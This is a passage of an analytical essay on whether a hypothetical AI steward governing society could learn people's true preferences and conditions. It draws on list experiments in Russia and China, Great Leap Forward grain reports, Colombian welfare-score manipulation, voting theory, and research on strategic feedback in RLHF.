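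Removing the chain of officials deals with Mill's point about finding honest subordinates. In human governments, information about a village may pass through a headman, a district office and a governor, and each can make it look a little better on the way. Feldstein, who studies how governments use AI for repression, argues in a paper that the technology already eases autocrats' problem of depending on agents whose loyalty they can't rely on. China's pollution monitors bypassed local officials by sending readings straight to Beijing, and a steward could collect data on harvests, hospital stocks and tax receipts the same way.

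But automation doesn't remove everyone who can interfere. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. The system worked as designed, but people with access entered what suited them. A steward would need its own sensors and machines, or would have to keep watching the people who ran them. If it used copies of itself instead, they would have no careers to advance, but they might all make the same mistake, whereas a human ruler has some chance that two officials will disagree.

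The last part of the case is that a steward would have evidence beyond what people say. It could see what they buy, where they go and whom they visit, and compare this with what similar people did under freer governments. For example, it could notice when a family that praises the local school moves to another district. It could also run small trials, such as opening a clinic in one town and counting how many people use it. Human rulers have had some of this evidence, but have never had the time to combine it for millions of people. How much this evidence would reveal is disputed, because people can also falsify their preferences through what they do.

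### Where the two views part

Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about how intelligent a steward would be, but also about whether it would have reliable sources of information. Yang's program improved when it could learn from people who had written more freely elsewhere, and the Chinese government's figures improved when it could bypass its officials. In both cases the gain came from a source that the usual pressures had not distorted. Optimists assume that a steward would have such sources for most of what it needed to know. Pessimists doubt this for preferences, particularly if one steward governed everyone, because there would then be no foreign population outside its power to compare with its own subjects.

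Optimists also treat fear of the ruler as the main cause of false reports. Pessimists can accept that a steward would be kind and still expect people to misreport for other reasons. They can add that people would have to decide whether to trust the steward before they had much experience with it.

The two views also make different assumptions about the task. Researchers who study autocrats have mostly asked whether a ruler can find a few opponents who are trying to escape notice. A steward might do well if it only needed to know roughly what most people want and could correct its mistakes as it went. It would need to know much more before doing something it couldn't easily reverse. Before building a dam in a valley, for example, it would need to know whether the inhabitants of a town there really agreed to leave.

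## How much subjects and officials actually hide

Suppose that 80 percent of the people in that town tell an interviewer they agree to leave. The real figure may be lower, because some may think it unwise to refuse. Researchers have tried to measure such gaps, mostly with list experiments, which estimate how common a sensitive opinion is without any respondent revealing their own. To find out how much officials hide, other researchers have compared official reports with satellite images and with citizens' original complaints.

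### How a list experiment works

A researcher randomly divides 2,000 townspeople into two groups. People in the first group read four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football", and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 2.1. The second group does the same with those four statements plus "I agree to leave the town", and its average is 2.7. Because the groups are random, the extra statement should account for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 percent of people agree with it. If 80 percent say they agree when asked directly, the gap is about 20 points.

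The method doesn't protect everyone. A person who agrees with none of the five statements reveals that he doesn't want to leave. Researchers therefore try to pick the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them or none of them.

The list experiment is also imprecise, because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. So the 60 percent in the example could easily be 52 or 68. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of the direct question.

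### Putin's approval ratings

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in January and March 2015, with about 1,600 respondents each time. In one January experiment, the control group saw the names of three politicians and supported 1.11 of them on average. The other group also saw Vladimir Putin's name and supported 1.92. The difference put his support at 81 percent, give or take about 10 points. When asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him. Across both surveys and two lists, the gap between the two measures was between 5 and 9 points.

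Some of Putin's critics may have lied even on the list, since anyone who answered "none" revealed that they did not support him. In a 2015 memo on the same surveys, the researchers calculated a worst case for January by assuming that everyone who claimed to support exactly one politician actually supported nobody. Putin's support would then have been 44 to 47 percent, but they thought it implausible that most of these people were lying.

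The list can also make a leader look less popular than he is. People may undercount when a list is longer, or a strong name may make the others on it look worse. To check for this, the researchers ran a list experiment on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticizing. His support was 60 percent when people were asked directly and 51 percent in the list experiment, a gap as large as Putin's. When the researchers used both methods to estimate the share of respondents over 55, each gave 28 percent, which suggests the problem may be specific to lists of political figures.

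Later surveys produced much larger gaps. By early 2021 the Russian security services had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the police had arrested him on his return to the country. Russians then had more reason to be careful, but Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found that the gap had also widened for figures nobody needed to be careful about:

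| Survey | Political figure | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader until 1982 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
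| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Most of the list figures have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Without the tests on Castro and Brezhnev, the researchers might have reported that a fifth of Russians were lying about Putin. They think it more likely that the lists undercounted support for politicians and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If the lists were accurate, Russians in 2021 must have been hiding their real opinions of Castro and Brezhnev while speaking openly about Navalny.

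If the lists undercounted support for everyone, considerably more Russians must have supported Navalny than the 22 percent who admitted it. Oddly, Russians would then have been mostly truthful about Putin while many hid their sympathy for his best-known opponent. The researchers also allow that the undercount may differ from one politician to the next, in which case these lists can't show how popular anyone is.

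Nobody knows exactly what causes the undercount, but careless answers may be one cause. A person who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three names and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, so carelessness pulls every estimate towards 50 percent. That might explain part of Putin's gap, but it can't explain why Castro's support fell from 56 percent to 34.

The surveys are more informative about changes in support than about its level. Between June 2021 and June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points when people were asked directly and by 15 to 17 points on the lists. If the undercount stayed about the same, the increase was real. A ruler who doesn't know how much to subtract from his ratings may still be able to tell whether his support is rising or falling.

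None of these methods reaches people who refuse to take part. Only 43 to 54 percent of those approached for the surveys of 2020 to 2022 agreed to participate, and the rest may have had different opinions or more to fear.

### Support for the war in Ukraine

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online during the first months of the war in Ukraine. When asked directly, 71 percent said they supported the war, but a list experiment produced an estimate of 61 percent. Hot Air's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) quotes their earlier figures of 68 and 53 percent, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 10 in the published article.

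The 10-point gap is smaller than the one for Castro in 2021 and 2022, so it may reflect the method rather than fear. However, an online survey about a war could have different faults from a face-to-face survey about politicians. Either way, the list still showed majority support for the war. Putin's ratings have also stayed high. The Levada Center, which ran the Putin surveys, put his approval at 85 to 87 percent in 2024 (IStories 2024).

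### Support for the government in China

In China, surveys regularly find that more than 90 percent of people trust or support the central government. In 2012 and 2013, the political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in a national face-to-face survey, which asked people how many items on a list applied to them but not which ones. The results differed from direct answers by only 4 points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, question this result. They think respondents had too little privacy, because an interviewer could check some of the supposedly harmless items, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers in such surveys have also reported seeing people count the items on their fingers.

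In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg published a survey that found gaps of about 25 points on several measures of support. Their online respondents were younger, richer, better educated and more urban than China as a whole. Carter and colleagues ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province.

Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked 1,602 internet users about different parts of the government in the spring of 2018. China had just abolished the limit of two terms for its president. The results of the three sets of surveys were:

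| Survey | Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the local government | 72% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
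| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The term limit figures leave out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. Based on the list experiment, only 44 percent of them supported the change, so many were probably opponents who didn't want to say so.

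Nicholson and Huang's figures suggest that people hide more about the central government than about local officials, and most of all about a decision that concerns the leader personally. But their list estimates have margins of error of about 20 points either way, because they weighted a small sample to resemble China's internet users. The 14-point gap for the central government is smaller than its margin of error. They also found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that people hide their views out of concern for image as well as fear.

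Carter and colleagues report an average gap in their surveys of 28.5 points in one part of their article and 25.5 in another. They regard their list figures as an upper limit on support, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. But the lists could equally have made support look too low, as they apparently did for Castro. The article's main text describes no test on a harmless subject.

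Their comparison between ethnic groups is harder to attribute to a flaw in the list method. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list method put their support about 20 points below that of the Han. If lists lowered everyone's count by the same amount, the order of the two groups would not reverse. However, minorities make up less than a tenth of China's population, so the estimates for them probably rest on few respondents.

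Carter and colleagues also conclude that fear keeps about 40 percent of people from protesting, although only 8 percent admit it. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were asked. The 8 percent are a share of those who said they would not protest, and these people had to give either fear or support for the government's policies as their reason. With the list question, people who felt both could agree that fear was a reason.

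### How large the bias usually is

Russia and China are among the places where researchers most expect people to lie. Blair and colleagues reviewed 264 list experiments and found much smaller gaps on many other sensitive subjects. On average, they found no clear sign that people hid prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation, though they had expected it. People did underreport selling their votes, by about 8 percentage points.

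Of the subjects examined separately, support for authoritarian governments had the largest average gap between answers to direct questions and list estimates. Across 21 studies, people overstated their support by an average of 14 points, plus or minus 7. In another 13 studies, where researchers expected people to hide opposition, people understated it by about 8 points. The second figure may be better evidence of fear, because undercounting by the lists can't explain it. Undercounting would make a popular leader's honest supporters look dishonest, but it would also make the lists find fewer opponents, and they found more than direct questions did.

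Blair and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to what respondents believe. A person has a reason to misreport only if he thinks somebody he cares about or fears could learn his answer, would prefer a particular one, and would punish him or others for a different one. A small change in the question can affect whether he has such a reason. In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, about as many people admitted receiving money from a politician when asked directly as the list experiment indicated. Far fewer admitted that the money had influenced their vote.

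In 98 of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues examined, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Studies that found nothing may also have gone unpublished, and several researchers told them they had dropped such projects. Of the 166 experiments with enough data to check, 160 passed a standard test for faults in the list, but passing doesn't rule out a general undercount.

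A small gap doesn't prove that everyone is honest. If some people exaggerate their support for a policy to please the government and others hide theirs to please their neighbours, the errors can cancel out. The list can't correct dishonesty that protects a person's self-image, because the respondent still knows what he is counting. It also measures what people think after years of propaganda, which may differ from what they would think with a free press.

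### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

Officials' reports have sometimes been much further from the truth. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to move China's farmers into huge communes and industrialize the country within a few years. Local leaders competed to announce record harvests. The government put that year's grain output at 375 million tonnes, but later reduced the figure to about 200 million.

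These reports affected how much grain the state took from the villages. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state collected roughly 40 percent of it and later sold some back to rural areas. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million.

Mao also received reports of shortages, but he had reasons to doubt them. In February 1959 he circulated a report from Guangdong province claiming that villages were hiding grain. Villagers did have a reason to hide some, since the state would take whatever it found. Officials then searched for hidden grain, and a village that had none looked much like one that was hiding it. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him, which showed other officials that they might be punished for honesty.

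False reports were only part of the cause. In a 2011 article, the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provinces led by alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who had no vote and hoped for promotion, handed over about 3 percentage points more of their harvest than provinces led by full members. Kung and Chen attribute about 17 percent of the excess death rate to this difference in rank. Their study supports the view that ambition made officials dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much they lied. An ambitious leader could have known the true harvest and sent the grain anyway.

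Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared proposed another cause in 2015. They found that China produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation, had the government distributed it evenly. Death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern. They explain this by a rule under which the government took a larger share from productive regions and set the amounts in advance.

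For example, suppose everyone needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. The state expects a fertile region to produce 300 kilograms per person and a poor one 220, so it fixes their quotas at 100 and 20. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 240 and 176, the fertile region keeps only 140 kilograms per person and the poor one 156. Both go hungry, the fertile region more so, even though nobody lied and the state took only what it had planned to take. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. The two studies use different methods, so their percentages can't be added, or subtracted from the total, to find the share caused by false reports.

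### Growth figures and night lights

Satellite measurements of light at night offer a check on economic figures, because places generally give off more light as they grow richer. In a 2022 article, the economist Luis Martinez compared this light with the growth governments reported. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstated their annual growth by as much as 35 percent, so a government might report growth of 2.7 percent when the economy had grown by 2 percent.

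Light may not follow growth in the same way everywhere. A country that builds highways becomes brighter than one that expands its banks, even if both grow equally fast. Martinez allowed for many differences of this kind and still found the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating. For example, it grew once countries became too rich to qualify for a form of World Bank aid and no longer had a reason to look poor. This makes exaggeration a more convincing explanation, though his estimate is an average and can't show whether any one government lied.

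His results also don't show whom the figures deceived. A ruler may have ordered his statisticians to inflate growth, or he may have believed governors who inflated it. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, was wary of reported output when he was running Liaoning province. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, he told the US ambassador in 2007 that he judged the province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Those figures were harder to fake, although his subordinates might have started to manipulate them too if they had known he relied on them.

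### Complaints that officials leave out

Satellites cannot detect some facts about officials, such as a bribe paid for a building permit. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen studied what happens when citizens in China report such things. For a 2018 article, they obtained internal reports from an agency that monitored online complaints and summarized them for higher officials. They compared these reports with the original posts.

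The agency tended to leave out complaints of corruption that involved lower officials or people connected to them through patronage. It rarely invented anything. The higher officials therefore received accurate accounts of some complaints but could not tell from the reports what was missing.

This is strong evidence of concealment because Pan and Chen had both the complaints and the reports. But it comes from one set of internal documents, and other places may handle complaints differently. An agency has to leave most posts out of a summary, although a shortage of space wouldn't explain why it favoured people with the right connections. The complaints were public, so a suspicious superior could have asked someone else to read them. The system failed because the people responsible for passing on the complaints had ties to the people named in them.

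### Which information is scarcest

The largest errors in these studies are about local conditions, such as the size of a harvest. The first official figure for the 1958 harvest was almost twice the later one, whereas even the larger gaps in Chinese surveys are below 40 points. But a ruler can correct many such errors by weighing grain or measuring air quality, as China's government did when it automated its pollution monitors. Misconduct by officials is harder to uncover because someone inside the administration often has to report it.

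Information about loyalty is probably the scarcest of all. No instrument measures loyalty, and a list experiment still depends on what people choose to say. Even a perfect list experiment would show only how many people oppose a ruler, not how much open opposition each would need to see before joining in, so it couldn't predict when they would act.

How much people hide varies too widely for a ruler to apply a standard correction. If 85 percent of his subjects say they support him, subtracting the average bias of 14 points gives 71 percent. But Blair and colleagues expect only half of such surveys to have a bias between 4.5 and 23.9 points, according to the corrected figures in their *Errata*. His real support would be between about 61 and 80 percent in that half, and outside that range in the rest.

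## Whether people would misreport to a steward they do not fear

List experiments are meant for people who are afraid or embarrassed to answer honestly. A family that claims to be poorer than it is to get free health insurance may be neither. It might even lie more readily to a gentle official than to a harsh one, since the gentle one is less likely to punish a lie. An AI steward that nobody feared would still face this kind of strategic misreporting whenever its decisions depended on what people told it.

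### Exaggerating a rating

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example in which someone misreports even though no money or punishment is involved. Three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. One thinks the response deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If everyone is honest, the average is 5. The first rater wants the result closer to 3, so he reports 0 and the average falls to 4.

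If the other two expect him to report 0, they can exaggerate too, each reporting 9 to bring the average up to the 6 they wanted. The first rater can't go below 0, so none of the three can now do better by changing their answer. The developer receives ratings of 0, 9 and 9 and sees a bitter dispute, although the raters' actual views differ by 3 points.

If the developer uses the median instead, the first rater gains nothing by lying. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it is still 6 if he reports 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that this works as long as each person only wants to bring the result closer to their own rating. But the median would also be 6 if the first rater honestly thought the response deserved a 0 because it insulted his religion. A steward that relied on medians would remove the reason to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly the minority felt.

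### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Honest reports are harder to get when people choose among several options than when they rate something on a single scale. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on whether to build a clinic, a school or a park, and the option with the most votes wins. Forty people want the clinic most, 35 want the school most, and 25 want the park most, with the school second and the clinic last. If everyone votes honestly, the clinic wins with 40 votes. If the park's supporters vote for the school, it wins with 60 and they get their second choice instead of their last. A steward that took these votes at face value would conclude that the park was nobody's first choice.

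A voting rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that, in general, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one particular person. Their theorem applies when at least three options can win, people may rank the options in any order, and the rule picks one winner from the rankings without using chance or payments. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against your favourite can only help the other option.

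The theorem means that under any other rule somebody could gain by lying in at least one situation, not that most people could gain in most elections. To gain by lying, the park's supporters had to know that the park would lose and that the school had a chance. Conitzer and colleagues point out that voters have less incentive to manipulate when they know little about each other's preferences or about the rule, but that a designer often can't guarantee this. A steward that published what people wanted and explained its decisions would give them the information they needed to misreport well, but keeping these things secret would make it harder to trust.

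### Ways around the theorem

One way around the theorem is to ask only questions on which people's preferences have a simple shape. On a speed limit, for example, most people have a favourite number and like other limits less the further they are from it. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, with preferences like these, no one can gain by misreporting their favourite if the median of the reported favourites is chosen.

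*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) extends the idea to people who report a range, such as evaluators who say how far left or right a chatbot's answer may lean. If three evaluators accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, a median rule takes the middle lower limit and the middle upper limit, which gives 2 to 5. Miller finds that rules of this kind are strategyproof if people's preferences over ranges have a similarly simple shape, but that averaging everyone's limits equally is not. The result doesn't help the town, because a clinic, a school and a park don't lie along a line.

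Another way is to charge people for their influence, an approach that the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed. Suppose three farms are deciding whether to dig a canal. After paying its share of the cost, farm A would gain 50, while B and C would lose 20 each. Each farm reports its gain or loss, and they dig the canal if the total is positive. Any farm whose report changes the decision pays a charge equal to the loss it causes the others. If everyone is honest, the total is 10 and they dig. Without A the total would be −40, so A pays 40 and is still 10 better off. Reporting a gain of 500 wouldn't change A's bill. If A would gain only 30, it could still get the canal by exaggerating, but it would pay 40 and end up 10 worse off.

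The charge gives each farm a reason to report honestly. But the farms can't give the 40 to B and C as compensation, because B and C would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Rich people also find it easier to pay, so the rule gives their wishes more weight. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charges of this sort for people whose feedback trains an AI. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think such payments are often impractical.

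A steward could also draw one resident's name at random and build whatever that person wants. Nobody would have a reason to lie, because a resident's answer matters only if the steward draws their name, and then it decides everything. But this method can miss a good compromise. Suppose three people each have a different favourite, worth 10 to them and nothing to the other two, and all three value a fourth option at 9. The fourth option is worth 27 in total, but the draw never picks it. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options. His proof still assumes that people may have any preferences.

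### The revelation principle

The revelation principle seems more hopeful. For any set of rules and any stable pattern of behaviour under them, even one in which everybody lies, another set of rules leads to the same outcomes and makes honesty each person's best choice, provided the others are honest too. Under the new rules, the designer asks people for the truth and then does for them what they would have done themselves under the old rules.

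For example, suppose two people bid for a painting, the winner pays what he bid, and each does best by bidding half of what the painting is worth to him. The auctioneer could instead ask each bidder what it is worth to him and promise to bid half that amount for him. A bidder who values the painting at 80 can then say so, and he pays 40 if he wins. He has no reason to report a lower figure, because the auctioneer already lowers it for him.

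People therefore tell the truth and still get what they would have gained by lying. In the earlier example of the ratchet effect, a steward who promised to go on taking only 100 sacks of grain could learn that the village can pay 120.

This works only if the villagers believe the promise, which is why the principle requires commitment. In 2001 the economists Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed that when a decision-maker can't fully commit, people may tell the truth only some of the time under the best arrangement.

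### Feedback that trains an AI

A steward might learn what people want the way companies now train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to estimate how much people would like any response, and trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied what happens when labellers answer strategically. In their setting, several labellers with different preferences each compare a fixed set of pairs, and each may answer as if he had other preferences. The training method is designed to maximize the labellers' average satisfaction.

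One of their examples has two labellers. In concrete terms, suppose the first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each of them, or 1 in total, and B is worth only 0.75, so the model learns to give A. Now suppose the first labeller answers as if he disliked warmth as much as he likes brevity. A then appears to be worth 0 to him and 0.5 in total, while B's total is still 0.75. The model learns to give B, which raises the first labeller's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

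A single labeller can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose he slightly prefers a response that ends with a proverb and that everyone else finds useless. Nobody cares about proverbs, but he can answer as if he cared about them intensely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a lie like this can make one recent training method perform almost arbitrarily badly for the group, even if the liar gains almost nothing.

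The proposed remedy is a version of the median. The method uses each labeller's choices to estimate how much weight he gives to each quality, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each quality across labellers and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights that the data allow. If most labellers dislike proverbs, one who likes them can't move the median by exaggerating how much he likes them.

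The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimates from a limited number of comparisons can be wrong, and a labeller may be able to exploit the errors. His maximum possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons would roughly halve it. The guarantee also assumes that the model can vary each quality independently, for example by making its answers warmer without making them longer.

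Without an assumption of this kind, removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce overall satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible satisfaction. Suppose one of ten labellers values response A at 1 and response B at almost 1, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. A dictatorship of the first labeller, which is strategyproof, chooses A, worth about 1 in total, when B would have been worth about 10.

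*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how large the loss is with real preferences. It describes a strategyproof method as one that offers each person a menu of possible model behaviours and gives them their favourite item on it. Nothing the person reports can lengthen the menu. One such method draws one person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A developer can also train a single model to give the same results on average.

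This method does worst when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The majority usually wins the draw, although the group loses far more than the majority gains, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can destroy nearly all of the achievable satisfaction. They then applied the method to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and accidents involving self-driving cars. It lost only a limited part of the best achievable satisfaction, because such lopsided conflicts didn't arise in those data. They might arise more often for a steward, which would have to decide about things like a minority's sacred sites.

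Wojtowicz and colleagues also found conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. The method must pool everyone's answers without tracking who gave them, people must always choose the response they prefer, and the questions in training must resemble those the model will face later. Under these conditions, a labeller who can only say "A" or "B" has no way to exaggerate. Real people are less consistent, so someone who barely prefers A might pick it six times out of ten when answering honestly, and could exaggerate by picking it every time.

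### Poverty scores in Colombia

A Colombian welfare scheme offers evidence of what happens when people could gain a lot by lying. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed residents of poorer neighbourhoods for a Census of the Poor. A family's answers about its housing, utilities, education and members produced a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidized public health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people.

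At first many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around local elections. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials learned the formula for the score. The distribution of scores then dropped sharply at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also picked out municipalities where an unusually large share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent had scores below 47, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997.

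Household surveys from the same years, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, showed no such break, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation. In most cases the recorded score also matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had mostly altered the answers rather than the score. The break was larger where mayoral elections were close, and there was some evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organizations.

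The pattern suggests that local politicians arranged much of the cheating to win votes. A steward that interviewed families itself would not need local officials, but the families would still have their own reasons to lie. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing other families' children, and cite a study documenting cheating by individuals in a later version of the census. A steward could try to keep its formula secret, but families it turned down would want to know why, and they could learn a lot by comparing themselves with neighbours who had qualified.

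### Neighbours' reports in India

People may also misreport to help somebody else. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) studied about 1,300 owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati. In groups of four to six neighbours, the owners ranked each other on matters such as profits and how well each would use a cash grant. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen third of the owners $100 each, about 40 days' earnings for a typical business.

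The neighbours were good at identifying which businesses would earn the most from extra money. The average business earned a return of 9.4 percent a month on it, but Hussam and colleagues estimate that those ranked in the top third by their neighbours earned between 24 and 30 percent. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), which the researchers wrote themselves, following the rankings would have more than tripled the growth that the random grants produced. Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the main results in their replication, *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, and found one minor coding error.

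To find out whether people would lie, the researchers told half of them that their rankings would affect who received a grant and the other half that the rankings were only for research. People who thought they could influence the grants favoured their friends and relatives more. They had no reason to fear the researchers, who were offering money to their neighbourhood.

Half of the participants also received payments for accuracy, which almost eliminated the favouritism. Nobody knew the true answers at the time, so the payments rewarded reports that fitted what the rest of the community said. Hussam and colleagues report that it also helped to have participants give their rankings where the others could hear them.

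A steward could probably use these methods to learn facts that several people know, such as which shop is well run. They work less well for finding out what a person wants, because nobody else can confirm it. Paying people to agree with their neighbours can also reward the preference falsification that Kuran describes. If everyone expects the others to praise the headman's son, each of them earns the most by praising him too. Making people speak in front of one another would add to the pressure to conform.

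Even a perfect incentive to be honest works only if people understand it. In Israel, a strategyproof procedure assigns applicants to graduate programmes in psychology. The economists Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that applicants often claimed to prefer a place without funding to the same place with funding, although this couldn't help them and could cost them the money. Some apparently thought that asking for less would improve their chances. People might try to outwit a steward in the same way, even if it truthfully told them that honesty was their best choice.

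### How people treat AI systems today

Nobody has tested how people would report to an AI that governs them, but researchers have studied how people behave when an AI learns from them or judges them. In a 2024 article, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool described five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. These participants rejected more unfair offers than others did, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. They did so even when they would never play against the AI themselves, and many continued to do so in a later session that no longer trained anything.

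These participants were not cheating for their own benefit, but a steward that learned from their choices would overestimate how much people normally give up to avoid an unfair deal. It might instead have learned something valuable about the standards they wanted it to follow, and it couldn't easily tell from the choices alone whether they reflected those standards or how people normally behave.

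*AI assessment changes human behavior*, by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse (PNAS, 2025), reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and as less intuitive and emotional, than people who expected a human assessor. They did this because they believed an AI would value analytical qualities. People could therefore give a steward distorted answers because of what they imagine it wants, even if it has no such preference.

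Some research suggests that people are franker with machines. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants answered personal questions from a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid of disclosing things, and tried less hard to make a good impression, than those who believed a person controlled it. Concern for image might therefore distort what people tell a steward less than what they tell a human ruler. But the computer in this experiment had no power over the participants, and people might be less frank with a machine that decided where they could live.

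The same lack of embarrassment can make lying easier when money is involved. Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal (2022) paid people according to the coin tosses they reported, which nobody could check. Participants cheated about three times as much when reporting to a machine as when reporting to a person. Together, the two experiments suggest that people might tell a steward more about their private troubles than they would tell an official, but also make more false claims for benefits.

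### Whether abundance would remove the motive

An optimist could reply that people lie about their needs because there isn't enough for everyone. The Colombian families wanted health insurance, and if everyone had it, nobody would need a low score to get it. A steward that made society very rich could give people most of what they asked for without checking their claims. Some claims would still be false, but they would do little harm.

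This reply is strong for goods that a steward could produce in any quantity, but weaker for things that can't be multiplied, such as a house on a particular beach or a seat on a town council. It also doesn't apply to decisions that everyone has to live with. The three people rating the chatbot were not competing for anything scarce, but they wanted different results and only one was possible. A rich town still has to decide whether to flood its valley. Wealth could make people care less about losing such a decision, though many of the most bitter disputes, such as those over religion, have little to do with material need.

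### One person among billions

Another reply is that a single person has too little influence to make lying worthwhile. When the first rater changed his answer from 3 to 0, he moved the average of three ratings by one point. Among a billion raters, he would move it by three billionths of a point. Kuran assumes that people feel some discomfort when they misstate their views, and even slight discomfort would outweigh so small a gain. The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish have shown that under many rules the gain from misreporting disappears as the number of participants grows.

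However, a person with no influence also loses nothing by giving the answer that makes him look good. And many of a steward's decisions would concern one household or village. Colombia's census covered millions of people, but each family's answers determined its own insurance, so its reason to lie didn't shrink as the census grew.

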